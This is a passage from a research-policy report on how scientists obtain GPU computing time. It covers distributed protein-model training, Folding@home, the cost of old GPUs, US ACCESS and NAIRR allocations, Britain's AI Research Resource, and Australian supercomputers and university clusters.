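hours of machine time. With an interruption every 10 hours, a 20-hour job takes about 64 hours. If the program saves its progress every hour, the job behaves like 20 one-hour jobs and takes about 21 hours, plus the time for copying files and waiting for new machines.

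### Training protein models at 13 sites

Ian Ross and colleagues in Wisconsin tested whether a model could be trained this way, using METL, a protein language model from the university's Gitter laboratory. METL first learns from about 10 million protein simulations, and researchers can then fine-tune it on as few as 100 laboratory measurements. One pass through the simulation data took 18 to 25 hours, according to *Throughput Machine Learning* (Ross, 2025). After each pass, the team deliberately moved the model to another site.

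One version of METL needed about 60 GB of GPU memory, which few machines in the OSPool have. The team therefore added allocations on four academic supercomputers and AWS, and used HTCondor to send jobs there too. *The PATh to NAIRR* (Ross, 2026) reports that the team trained more than 30 models in 1,261 passes, on nine types of GPU at 13 sites. This took 19,695 GPU-hours, enough to keep four GPUs busy for nearly seven months. The jobs moved about 43 terabytes of data, or 34 GB per pass, because they had to transfer the training data along with the model.

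The models learned about as well as those trained on a single machine or type of GPU, but their results varied more. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026), from the Wisconsin centre that develops HTCondor, reports no loss of quality, a slightly stronger claim than Ross's. Ross doesn't say how many interruptions there were or how many individual GPUs were used in total. The team planned the moves between sites, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can change GPUs partway through training than that it can cope with frequent interruptions.

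Extra machines don't make a single model finish sooner, because each pass starts from the result of the one before. At 20 hours a pass, 30 passes take at least 25 days. The team saved time by training many models at once.

The experiment also took a lot of staff time. By April 2025, the first model to move between sites had completed only eight of about 30 passes. Jobs failed for reasons that were hard to trace, and one default setting was designed for jobs that finish within ten hours. Each supercomputer had its own rules, and many required a second login step that made automation difficult. Ross wrote a program to manage all this, which a biology group without a programmer probably couldn't do.

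The team is now working on smaller models that each cover one protein. These fit on far more of the available GPUs and finish sooner, so they are less likely to be interrupted.

### Jobs that can and can't be split

The Wisconsin team never spread one model over several sites at the same time. When several GPUs train a model together, they combine their gradients before every adjustment of its parameters, which happens about 143,000 times for the language model Pythia-1B. At two bytes per parameter, each machine must send at least 2 GB each time, which takes 16 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection. The 64 A100s that originally trained the model took less than two seconds per adjustment, so over such a connection they would have been waiting about 90% of the time. Bede's internal network could send the same 2 GB in about 0.16 seconds.

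GPUs training a model together have to wait for the slowest one, and training stops if one goes offline. Some newer methods reduce network traffic by combining results only once every few hundred steps, but the machines still need enough memory for the model and have to stay available for long periods.

Jobs that don't exchange data are much easier to split across machines. A parameter sweep runs the same program many times with different settings, and each run can go to a different machine. The members of a weather ensemble are usually separate forecasts, so they can be split the same way. Inference also works well, and Ross (2024) gives the example of extracting information from 18 million scientific articles. A group could give each machine a few thousand articles and collect the answers at the end.

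### Folding@home

Each step of a molecular simulation depends on the previous one, so a single long simulation is hard to split among computers. Folding@home, a project that began in 2000, instead runs many short simulations that start from different shapes of the same protein. A volunteer's computer downloads one of these pieces, called a work unit, and works on it for tens of minutes to a few days. It contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and end.

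The researchers then group similar shapes and count how often the protein moves from one group to another. They can use these counts to estimate how often much slower changes occur, even if no single simulation is long enough to show one from start to finish. They can also start the next batch of simulations from the shapes most likely to lead to new ones.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the project grew from about 30,000 active volunteer devices to more than a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) estimates its peak capacity at 1.01 exaflops, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer in the paper's comparison. The estimate comes from counting devices and assuming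 that each was slower than a card from before 2015, so the real capacity may well have been higher. The comparison with Summit is only rough, because Summit's GPUs could exchange data quickly and the volunteers' could not.

The project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of the virus's proteins moving. The simulations showed the spike protein opening much further than it had in laboratory images, which helped explain how antibodies could reach parts that had looked buried. They also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might bind.

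Most of that capacity has since gone. By the project's own count, which is less conservative than the paper's, it fell from 2.43 exaflops in April 2020 to about 0.025 exaflops in October 2025, or roughly 1 per cent of the peak. That is still far more than most laboratories have. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) describes new results on proteins involved in cancer, and a Microsoft team has used the project's data to train a model that imitates simulations with a fraction of the computation. The same post reports that the US government cut some grants in 2025, which matters because even a project with free computers has to pay its staff. AlphaFold now does much of the protein structure prediction, and Folding@home concentrates on how proteins move.

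An outside group can't simply send its jobs to these volunteers. Eight laboratories were running projects on Folding@home in 2020. A group that started its own project would have to attract volunteers and check their results. BOINC Central, a shared pool at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts other researchers' jobs, but in November 2026 it was delivering only about 3.8 trillion operations a second, less than one modern gaming graphics card.

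### The cost of keeping an old GPU

Volunteers pay for their own electricity, but a university has to pay for the electricity its old GPUs use. The table compares four V100s that a group already owns with one new H100. The H100's rated double-precision speed and memory speed are about four times those of a V100, so both options should do about the same amount of simulation. The costs are for one year at 80 per cent use, with electricity at 12.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, and exclude cooling.

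| Item | Four old V100s | One new H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ($40,000 over five years) | $0 | $8,000 |
| Electricity | $1,420 | $890 |
| Spare parts (assumed) | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total before staff time | $2,420 | $8,890 |

The electricity figures assume 300 watts for each V100 and 700 for the H100, plus 400 watts for the rest of the V100 computer and 300 for the rest of the H100 computer. A 1,000-hour simulation would use 1,600 kilowatt-hours on the V100s and 1,000 on the H100. The extra 600 kilowatt-hours would cost about $76, which is small compared with the price of a new card.

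Staff time matters more. Keeping the V100s saves $6,470 a year, which would pay for about four extra hours of a student's work a week at $30 an hour, or less than two hours of an engineer's at $75. Building old versions of PyTorch and tracing failed jobs could easily take that long, especially if each student has to learn how to do this from scratch.

The V100s do worse at machine learning. An H100's rated speed at 16-bit arithmetic is about eight times a V100's, so the group would need eight V100s to match it. Electricity and spare parts for eight would cost about $4,840 a year, and the saving would fall to about $4,050, enough to pay for only two and a half hours of a student's time a week.

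Old GPUs are also a poor choice for a university that has run out of power or cooling. The US supercomputer Frontier does 3.3 times as many operations as its predecessor, Summit, for the same power, according to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*. Replacing old GPUs could therefore allow much more research there without building work. A group with a spare power socket and a simulation program that already runs on its V100s has less reason to replace them.

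## Applying: national allocations in the United States

A group can also get free GPU time by applying for an allocation on a national machine. NSF has supported a programme for this since 2001, first as TeraGrid, then as XSEDE from 2011 and as ACCESS since 2022. ACCESS handles the applications but owns no computers. Universities and research centres run the machines.

Demand has grown quickly. Nearly 59,000 people had held an allocation by June 2026, according to ACCESS's *Impact* (2026). ACCESS has twice as many projects as XSEDE had, and AI-related activity has grown tenfold since the programme began.

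### The four ACCESS tiers

ACCESS grants most time as credits, which researchers exchange for hours on a particular machine. A credit is worth about an hour on one processor core, or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An hour on a GPU requires more credits. Since March 2025, each computing centre has been able to change its own exchange rate to attract users to an underused machine or respond to high demand.

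The table shows the limits in ACCESS's *Project Types*. The GPU-hour figures assume 75 credits per GPU-hour, but the actual rate depends on the machine.

| Tier | Credits | GPU-hours (assumed rate) | Written request | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | 5,300 | A short summary | Staff check that the project is eligible and suits the machine |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 20,000 | One page | The same check |
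| Accelerate | 3 million | 40,000 | Three pages | A panel judges the plan |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | – | Ten pages, plus test results | A panel meets twice a year |

ACCESS releases half the credits at the start and the other half after a progress report. Even the first half of an Explore award, about 2,700 GPU-hours at the assumed rate, would be enough to train OpenFold to 90 per cent of its final accuracy. Renting H100s for the 20,000 GPU-hours in a Discover award would cost $59,000 at $2.95 an hour, although the GPUs on a national machine may well be older.

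ACCESS policy allows projects in any field of study. The head of a project must work at a US university, non-profit organisation, federal research centre or company, and must be prepared to publish the results. Applicants don't need a grant, but those without one can have only one research project, and reviewers also judge the scientific merit of their work. PhD students can lead Explore and Discover projects if their adviser signs a letter. Retired and self-employed researchers can't take part at all.

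### A biologist's application

Suppose a biologist with a three-year grant wants to run 7,700 GPU-hours of AlphaFold predictions, the same number used for PPIscreenML. The work would occupy all four of the laboratory's own GPUs for eleven weeks. The biologist doesn't yet know how long each prediction takes on a national machine, so an Explore request is a sensible start. The request must include a summary of the work, a CV and details of the grant.

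ACCESS usually decides on applications within a day. In *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*, Deems (2026) gives figures from his time as head of ACCESS allocations. ACCESS approved 91 per cent of projects, and in 2024 the median wait for a decision was about 16 hours, though official policy allows two weeks.

The biologist now has 200,000 credits but no GPU time, and has to choose a machine and ask to exchange some of the credits for time on it. At the assumed rate, 15,000 credits can be exchanged for 200 GPU-hours, enough to time a sample of predictions. The centre that runs the machine usually approves the exchange in about a day. But it can refuse if the work doesn't suit the machine or the machine is too busy, so an ACCESS award doesn't guarantee time on any particular GPU.

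In 2024, a typical project took nine days to go from preparing the request to running its first job. More than half of that time passed after the centre approved the exchange. Accounts are usually ready by then, so much of the remaining delay probably comes from researchers preparing their programs and data.

After the trial, the biologist can upgrade to Discover with a one-page description. The first installment is half the Discover limit minus the credits already used, or 735,000 credits. That covers 9,800 GPU-hours, more than the project needs. The jobs then wait in the machine's queue with other users' jobs.

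Deems advises applicants to write about computing rather than repeat their grant proposal. ACCESS doesn't review the science if a funder has already done so. It helps to say whether the work could run on more than one type of machine, or without a GPU. For example, the database search that comes before an AlphaFold prediction can run without one.

### Requests above three million credits

One grant can receive at most three million credits over its lifetime. At the assumed rate, that would be enough to pre-train the largest AION-1 astronomy model, but not quite enough for PlantCAD2. A group that needs more has to submit a Maximize request.

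Applicants must show the panel how their program's speed changes as it uses more processors, preferably with measurements from the machine they are requesting. If a training run takes ten hours on four GPUs and six hours on eight, the larger setup uses 48 GPU-hours instead of 40, and the applicant should explain why finishing sooner is worth the extra eight GPU-hours. Applicants must also list the other computers they can use. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* says that a request can be rejected if this list or the measurements are missing, and that most cuts and refusals are mainly due to poor justification of the amount requested.

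The next round opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027. The panel meets on 8 March, and projects start on 1 April. A group that misses the January deadline will probably have to wait until October, but it can run a smaller project in the meantime.

Most Maximize applicants get nearly all the time they ask for. In the round that closed in September 2024, the latest with figures in ACCESS's *Announcements*, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours to 90 projects, and the average project received 90 per cent of its request. ACCESS had received 91 proposals, apparently in the same round, and biophysics was among the most common fields.

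The missing 10 per cent may reflect doubts about individual plans more than a shortage, because ACCESS reported that it had room to award more time. But the average combines GPUs and ordinary processors, and a popular GPU machine can be full while others are idle. The figures are also two years old, and interest in AI has grown since.

Four million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 460 GPUs running continuously for a year. Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has more than twice that many GPUs. A few universities have computing power on the same scale as a large part of the national programme, although the four million GPU-hours covers only one of that year's two rounds and ACCESS also gives out GPU time through its smaller tiers.

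### The National AI Research Resource Pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot allocates computing time specifically for AI research and teaching. Congress called for a task force on the subject in a 2020 law, and the task force published its final report in January 2023. That October, an executive order gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024.

Deems lists 26 companies and non-profit organisations as partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud computing, NVIDIA offers GPU systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to their models. Other partners provide specialised chips, software or data. The public side of the pilot includes most of the machines available through ACCESS.

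The choice between them is mostly about time and purpose:

| | ACCESS (smaller tiers) | NAIRR Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Any field or method | AI only, in line with current priorities |
| Length | Often as long as the grant | Short |
| Proposal | A summary to three pages | Three pages |
| Usual wait | About one working day | Six to eight weeks |
| Company resources | Few | Clouds, GPU systems, models and software |

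The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* gives a shorter estimate for the pilot, with most reviews finished within a month. Deems's figure also includes processing after the review. The pilot has also added a start-up option, which provides a small fixed amount of computing time within two weeks.

For the biologist's AlphaFold predictions, ACCESS is the better choice because it is faster and the work needs no special resources. The pilot makes more sense for a group that wants to train a new protein model on a company's hardware or use a commercial language model to process thousands of papers. But companies choose what they contribute, so it is risky to plan a five-year project around one company's offer.

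### Blood vessels, galaxies and the atmosphere

Many scientists who use national machines work in fields far from computer science. At Weill Cornell Medicine, Margarida Rosa and George Khelashvili use ACCESS time to simulate MFSD2A, a protein that carries fatty molecules across cell membranes. They call the size and complexity of such systems a substantial challenge, and the allocation lets them overcome it. A team at UC San Diego uses its allocation to predict which astronauts are most likely to develop eyesight problems during spaceflight.

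Amanda Randles, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, simulates blood flow through the human body down to individual cells. Her team's program, HARVEY, could help doctors monitor heart disease without putting instruments into a patient. Following every cell takes so much computing that simulations usually cover only a short time. On Nexus, a new national supercomputer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the team can simulate longer periods and study how blood flow changes with everyday activity, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

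The very largest projects apply to the Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which awards time on machines such as Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge. A biologist who needs 7,700 GPU-hours for AlphaFold predictions has no reason to apply there. INCITE (2026) lists a 2026 award of 470,000 node-hours on Frontier to Brant Robertson, an astronomer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to look for new physics in the space between galaxies. A node is one of the computers that make up the machine, and each Frontier node has four GPUs, so the award comes to nearly 1.9 million GPU-hours. That is almost half of what ACCESS gave to all 90 projects in its 2024 round.

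Earth scientists have their own source of computing time, the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In autumn 2026, it offered university researchers up to 500,000 GPU-hours on its Derecho machine, which has 328 A100s (CISL's *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). That is about a third of what those GPUs can deliver in the six months between rounds. The centre was looking for projects that could use the GPUs, but its storage was so full that it planned to examine storage requests closely. A weather group might find it easier to get GPUs than storage for its forecasts.

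### The $35 million Operations Center

NSF is now turning the NAIRR Pilot into a permanent service. In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center received $35 million over five years to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single website for applications, coordinate the companies and universities that supply computing, and provide training and support, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026).

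New GPUs are not on that list. The whole $35 million would rent about 270 H100s for the five years at $2.95 an hour each, leaving nothing for staff to help people use them. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, expects researchers to run the largest jobs on the centre's own national facility, which NSF pays for separately. So the Operations Center could make GPUs much easier to find and apply for, but the amount available will depend on other budgets and on company donations.

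Better organisation would still help. Leaders of the ACCESS programme discussed complaints from the pilot's annual meeting in March 2026, and their minutes (ACCESS (2026)) list several unrelated to a shortage of GPUs. Users weren't sure which machines belonged to which programme. One could find a sample proposal only through YouTube, although ACCESS publishes samples.

Logging in is harder for people at small colleges, because many of these colleges don't belong to the network that lets researchers use a university account, and joining costs money. Their staff and students can create ACCESS accounts instead, but one leader said this is too much trouble for a class of 30. Some machines also require a second registration, and people get lost between the two steps. A single website could solve part of the problem if the computing centres agree on one way to log in.

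### The end of the current ACCESS awards

The awards that pay for ACCESS end in 2027. NSF originally planned to spend $57.5 million on five of them, according to its *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem*. The awards cover services such as allocations and user support, while NSF and others pay for the computers separately. The computers should therefore keep running, but someone else may have to decide who uses them.

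In February 2026, the centres that run the machines didn't know who that would be. The agenda in ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026) includes the question "What if the project ends and there is no next?" and another about whether the centres have the guidance they need to prepare for April 2027. The centres planned a workshop on the transition for late September.

The Operations Center is one possible successor. Stanzione expects it to help create "a single, coordinated service" for NSF's computing resources, which seems to go beyond running the pilot, but the only functions it has definitely agreed to take over are the pilot's.

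The timing is awkward for anyone applying now. Maximize projects from the coming round start on 1 April 2027, the month the centres are preparing for. Smaller projects can last as long as the grant that supports them, so the biologist's three-year project would outlast the awards that pay the people managing it. It is probably safest to do the most important runs early and keep copies of the results elsewhere.

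### Regional hubs and Nexus

NSF also plans to support up to ten state and regional AI infrastructure hubs through a $100 million programme announced in August 2026. It will make only one award per state or region. In each hub, universities, state and local governments, companies and charities will pool their money to build and run GPU clusters.

NSF will pay to coordinate each partnership, train teachers and employ technical staff, but it expects the partners to supply the computing. An equal split would give each hub $10 million, enough to employ 13 engineers for five years at $150,000 a year each if the hub spent it on nothing else. Many biology groups need engineers' help as much as they need GPUs.

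The design favours regions that already have money. A state with a large technology company or a willing donor can build a cluster and have NSF pay for the staff, while a poorer state might win an award and still struggle to buy GPUs. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell, which all sell computing equipment, are among the companies that intend to support hubs. A workshop in March had already considered how to govern the hubs and keep them running in the long term (CASC's *Envisioning NAIRR State and Regional Hubs* (2026)).

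Nexus adds to the supply more directly. Georgia Tech opened the machine to researchers nationwide in October 2026, with $20 million from NSF and help from the University of Illinois. Researchers elsewhere don't need a partner in Georgia, because at least 90 per cent of the machine's time is allocated through ACCESS. Nexus will also contribute to NAIRR. The NSF money is about 6 per cent of what a single donor, Schmidt Sciences, is giving Illinois for Garnet.

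### The National Academies' advice to NSF

NSF asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how it should plan its computing services. Their report, *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, came out in 2026, and their committee presented it in a public webinar on 12 November. "Cyberinfrastructure" here means computers, networks, data and software.

The committee found that the number of researchers who depend on these services and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It made three broad recommendations:

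- NSF should work with other federal agencies and with computer companies in "whole-of-nation" partnerships.
- It should give computing a higher place within the agency.
- It should concentrate on what students and researchers need most and can't get from their own institutions.

The growth of ACCESS and the server prices of 2026 both support the committee's finding. The spare capacity that ACCESS reported in late 2024 is harder to reconcile with it, though that capacity may have been on machines that few AI researchers wanted. Some committee members had a stake in the answer, including Randles, whose blood-flow research depends on large machines.

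The partnerships are already under way in NAIRR and the regional hubs. They bring in computing that NSF couldn't afford alone, but they also give companies and donors more influence over what researchers can use. The future of computing inside NSF is less clear. NSF was reorganising in January 2026, according to slides by the programme officer Apon (2026). Under the plan in the slides, its computing office, which supports more than 25,000 researchers and students, would stay together but lose its existing operations and support staff to a new arrangement.

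The third recommendation could have very different effects depending on how NSF applies it. A biologist at Harvard can get 16 GPUs on campus but not 1,000, so NSF would help that biologist most by building very large machines. A biologist at a small college may not be able to get even one GPU. NSF could follow the recommendation by spending the same money on either a few huge projects or thousands of small ones.

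### Deadlines, expiry and unfamiliar machines

Exploratory research is hard to plan in advance. Gil and Jha report that AI researchers often can't predict which experiments will work, yet a competitive proposal has to set out what they will do and what they expect to find. These researchers also work to conference deadlines and worry that a shared queue will delay their jobs when a deadline is close. ACCESS credits solve part of the planning problem, because a group doesn't have to choose a machine when it applies, but they don't give its jobs priority in the queue before a deadline.

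Unused time also expires. A Maximize project normally lasts a year. Suppose a group wins 40,000 GPU-hours from April, but the researcher who will use them can't start until October. To use them all, the group would have to run about nine GPUs day and night for six months. ACCESS allows one extension of up to six months, but the centre may reduce a large unused balance when the group requests the extension, and the panel may award less the following year. Smaller projects without a grant can get yearly extensions for up to five years.

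Moving a program to a national machine takes work too. Gil and Jha found that once students have set up their experiments on local GPUs, many groups don't think the move is worth the effort. The centres offer training and technical support, and most have common machine-learning software such as PyTorch ready to use. Biologists can sometimes avoid the work by using a web portal, where they fill in a form instead of using the supercomputer directly. More than 40 portals run scientific programs on ACCESS machines, including some for protein structure, genomics and electron microscopy.

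Since 2025, ACCESS security rules have required everyone on a project to have an email address that matches their institution. If one collaborator is registered with a Gmail address, the group can't request more credits, exchange them or extend the project. The project leader should check the list of users before the credits run out, especially if former students are still on it.

Renewal is the biggest uncertainty for long projects. A group with a Maximize award has to apply again every year, and approval depends partly on what it did with its previous award. When the panel recommends more time than a machine has, ACCESS cuts all the awards by a formula that takes more from large projects and favours those with NSF grants. A biologist whose money comes only from NIH could therefore lose more than an NSF-funded physicist with an equally good proposal.

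Applicants can appeal a reduced award within four weeks, and reviewers should answer within two. If the formula caused the cut, the appeal may have to wait for the next panel meeting, about six months later. A group can't appeal an outright rejection and has to submit a new request in the next round. A PhD student who needs a large allocation for three years has to pass three reviews in a row.

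## Applying: Britain's AI Research Resource and Australia's supercomputers

Britain and Australia both let researchers use national supercomputers for free, but Britain has recently added far more GPUs. It opened two AI supercomputers to applicants in July 2025 and has promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. In Australia, researchers request about three times as much computing time as the national machines can provide, and the government hasn't decided whether to replace the most powerful one.

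### Dawn and Isambard-AI

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, nearly five times as many GPUs as Harvard's Kempner Institute has. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). That is about $55,000 per chip, close to what Virginia paid for each of its 36. Official figures for the whole first phase range from £250 million to the £300 million given in the call for early projects, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The guidance puts expected spending on the two machines at more than £350 million by 2030, which may include running costs.

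A few early users could use about 400 of Dawn's GPUs in July 2024. Dawn and Isambard-AI were both in full service a year later, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At full capacity, Isambard-AI alone can deliver about 48 million GPU-hours a year, about twelve times what the US programme ACCESS gave its largest projects in the 2024 round.

Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users after a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said demand had been "pent up" and had exceeded expectations. Two users, John Lees and Danielle Paul, study cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart disease. Paul takes microscope images of cells, and Lees uses Isambard-AI to help work out how the proteins that build those cells go wrong.

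Moving a program to Isambard-AI or Dawn can take work. Isambard-AI's chips contain Arm processors, which can't run software compiled for ordinary PCs. Dawn's Intel GPUs can't run programs written for NVIDIA's CUDA. Common machine-learning software such as PyTorch has versions for both machines, but a specialised biology program may not.

### Ten thousand GPU-hours in three months

The guidance, which the government last updated in June 2026, lists three ways to apply:

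| Route | Intended for | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and tests, in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | None |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | None |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 16 January 2026 |

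A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough for a biologist who needs 7,700 GPU-hours of AlphaFold predictions, or for a group training any of the small academic weather models several times. But to use all the hours in three months, a group has to keep between four and five GPUs running day and night. The award includes no money, according to a copy of the funder's notice on Startup Networks, so the group must already employ someone who can start at once. Small ACCESS projects in the United States can last much longer than three months.

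Some medium-sized projects don't fit any of the routes. Training the largest AION-1 astronomy model took 24,000 GPU-hours, and training the largest PlantCAD2 model took 43,000. Both are too much for Gateway and too little for Innovator. OpenFold3-preview2, at 86,000, would fit Innovator, but that route had closed by June. According to the guidance, more routes for large projects will open. Until then, Gateway is the only one of the three open to university groups, and it offers half as much time as a small company can get through Rapid Access.

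### What users told London Economics

In November 2026, the government published a first evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. The contract was worth £265,224, according to BidStats' *PS24280*. London Economics assessed whether AIRR had improved access to computing, and whether this had led to more research, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the results of an evaluation of AIRR. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities. In a user survey, the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access. About two fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The evaluation also describes the speed of the set-up as "remarkable" by the standards of government building projects.

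These results rely largely on users' own accounts, and people who received free GPU time have a reason to speak well of the programme. The survey can't show how many of the new products would have existed anyway, perhaps a few months later on rented GPUs. It also leaves out researchers who never applied, whether because they hadn't heard of AIRR, couldn't adapt their software or had nobody free to do the work within three months. Fewer than half of Britain's universities had a project, and the survey doesn't show why the others had none.

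AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period London Economics studied, but London Economics warns that this is changing. One reason is Sovereign AI, a government venture fund that gives start-ups time on the machines as well as money. Neither machine had gained any chips by April 2026, according to Narayan, so new users have to share the same GPUs.

A companion report estimates that public spending on AI computing returns about £6 for every £1. The two machines had been in full service for little more than a year, so the estimate must depend heavily on assumptions about future benefits.

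### Forty billion GPU-hours

The government also commissioned Technopolis, another consultancy, to study future demand with London Economics. The study estimates that UK users need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon.

These totals are hard to believe. Meeting the current demand would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running nonstop all year, and meeting the 2031 demand would take about 126 million. At 700 watts each, those 126 million would draw 88 gigawatts, well above Britain's peak electricity demand. Newer chips do more work per watt and British companies can rent GPUs abroad, but the power draw would still be enormous.

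The current total also conflicts with the study's finding that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of UK demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn together can deliver at most 57 million, and other national machines can't make up the difference. If the two supplied the whole 15 per cent, total demand would be about 380 million GPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the published figure. Either the 15 per cent measures something other than GPU-hours, or the total is far too high.

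Almost half of users work on local or private clusters, and companies rely heavily on the commercial cloud. National machines provide just under a third of academics' computing. That figure may be an overestimate, because Technopolis thinks its survey probably overrepresents people who already use national machines.

To compare disciplines, Technopolis counted the research papers that refer to AI in five years of records from the OpenAlex database. The number grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. Because that growth probably started from a low level, and a historian can write about AI without using a GPU, the count is weak evidence of how many GPU-hours each field needs. It is better evidence that people with little experience of supercomputers will want to use AI. They may need small awards and technical help more than a very large machine.

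### The twentyfold expansion

The British government has promised to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030 and has set aside more than £1 billion for the expansion. Nineteen more machines like Isambard-AI would cost about £4.3 billion at the original price. The budget will be enough only if each pound buys about four times as much computing as it did for Isambard-AI, but server prices have risen sharply in 2026.

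If the government counts low-precision operations, newer chips could let it meet the target of twenty times the capacity with far fewer than twenty times as many GPUs. A climate group that needs double precision might then gain very little.

A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh should enter service in the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it. There was a long political argument about whether the previous government had set aside the money for it. The Edinburgh machine and the AIRR expansion could together cost up to £2 billion by 2030.

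The Bristol team wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI. Power may be as big an obstacle as money. Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee has started an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing capacity. The inquiry will examine electricity prices and grid connection delays.

### Gadi and Setonix

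Australia's two main national supercomputers are Gadi, at the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra, and Setonix, at the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Perth. Researchers apply for time on both through a yearly merit scheme. For 2026, the scheme received 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion hours in total, nearly three times the amount available, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

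On average, applicants could get little more than a third of what they requested, while large ACCESS projects in the United States got an average of 90 per cent in 2024. The Australian hours cover ordinary processors as well as GPUs, so they can't be compared directly with AIRR's awards.

The ratio is also only a rough measure of the shortage. Applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, while others may decide that applying isn't worth the effort. At Pawsey, at least, GPUs may be easier to get than the overall figure suggests. In a separate scheme for its partner universities and government bodies, requests exceeded capacity by 1.4 times for GPUs and 1.6 times for ordinary processors.

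Li (2025), in a submission to the government's consultation on research infrastructure, complains that the merit scheme grants too little of the time researchers request and that queues on both machines are long. In the Australian Department of Education's *NDRI Investment Plan Consultation Survey Summary*, respondents report too few GPUs to train weather, climate and ocean models. They also note that the national supercomputers lack secure systems for sensitive health data, so a medical group might not be able to use them even if it won time.

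The supply could soon shrink. Setonix, which cost A$48 million, opened in 2022, and its supported life ends in 2028. Mark Stickells, who runs Pawsey, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that a replacement would cost four to five times as much, largely because of rising prices. That would be A$190 million to A$240 million. Without a decision soon, he expects a "winding down and a closure". *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the two centres warned that current funding would pay for a smaller replacement for Gadi and none for Setonix.

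Andrew Rohl, the director of NCI, told the committee that his centre had 120 new GPUs, while Singapore had just opened a centre with 1,500 and South Korea had bought 8,500. The comparison makes Australia's position look worse than it is, because Gadi and Setonix together have about 3,000 GPUs, most of them older. Both directors were also asking for money. Even so, Isambard-AI has nearly twice as many GPUs as the two Australian machines combined.

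### GPUs at Australian universities

A group that can't get national time may be able to use its own institution's cluster. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025), written by people who run these clusters, compares eight universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, as of October 2024. The nine institutions had 2,241 GPUs, or 43 per cent of the total including those in Gadi and Setonix. Four of the nine had about three quarters of the institutional GPUs. The last column of the table divides each institution's GPUs by its active users.

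| Institution | GPUs | Active users | GPUs per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinburne | 300 | 328 | 91 |
| CSIRO | 444 | 650 | 68 |
| Monash | 490 | 897 | 55 |
| Melbourne | 408 | 915 | 45 |
| Adelaide | 200 | 450 | 44 |
| Western Australia | 38 | 150 | 25 |
| UNSW Sydney | 117 | 682 | 17 |
| Sydney | 108 | 657 | 16 |
| Queensland | 114 | 1,352 | 8 |

By this measure, Swinburne has about eleven times as many GPUs per researcher as Queensland. But astronomy accounts for 70 per cent of the use at Swinburne, and a national centre for gravitational-wave research helps pay for the machines. The type of GPU matters too. All of CSIRO's are H100s, while Monash's total includes small cards such as the T4. Sydney had only V100s, which PyTorch has since stopped supporting.

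A few people account for much of the activity on some clusters. At UNSW, one of the 682 users submitted 19 per cent of all jobs, and only nine ran more than 100,000 jobs each. A job can last seconds or days, so these counts don't show who used most of the processor time. At Sydney, six of the 657 users each took more than a million processor-hours, which together is at least 9 per cent of what the whole cluster could deliver in a year. Kitaeff and colleagues don't give similar figures for GPUs.

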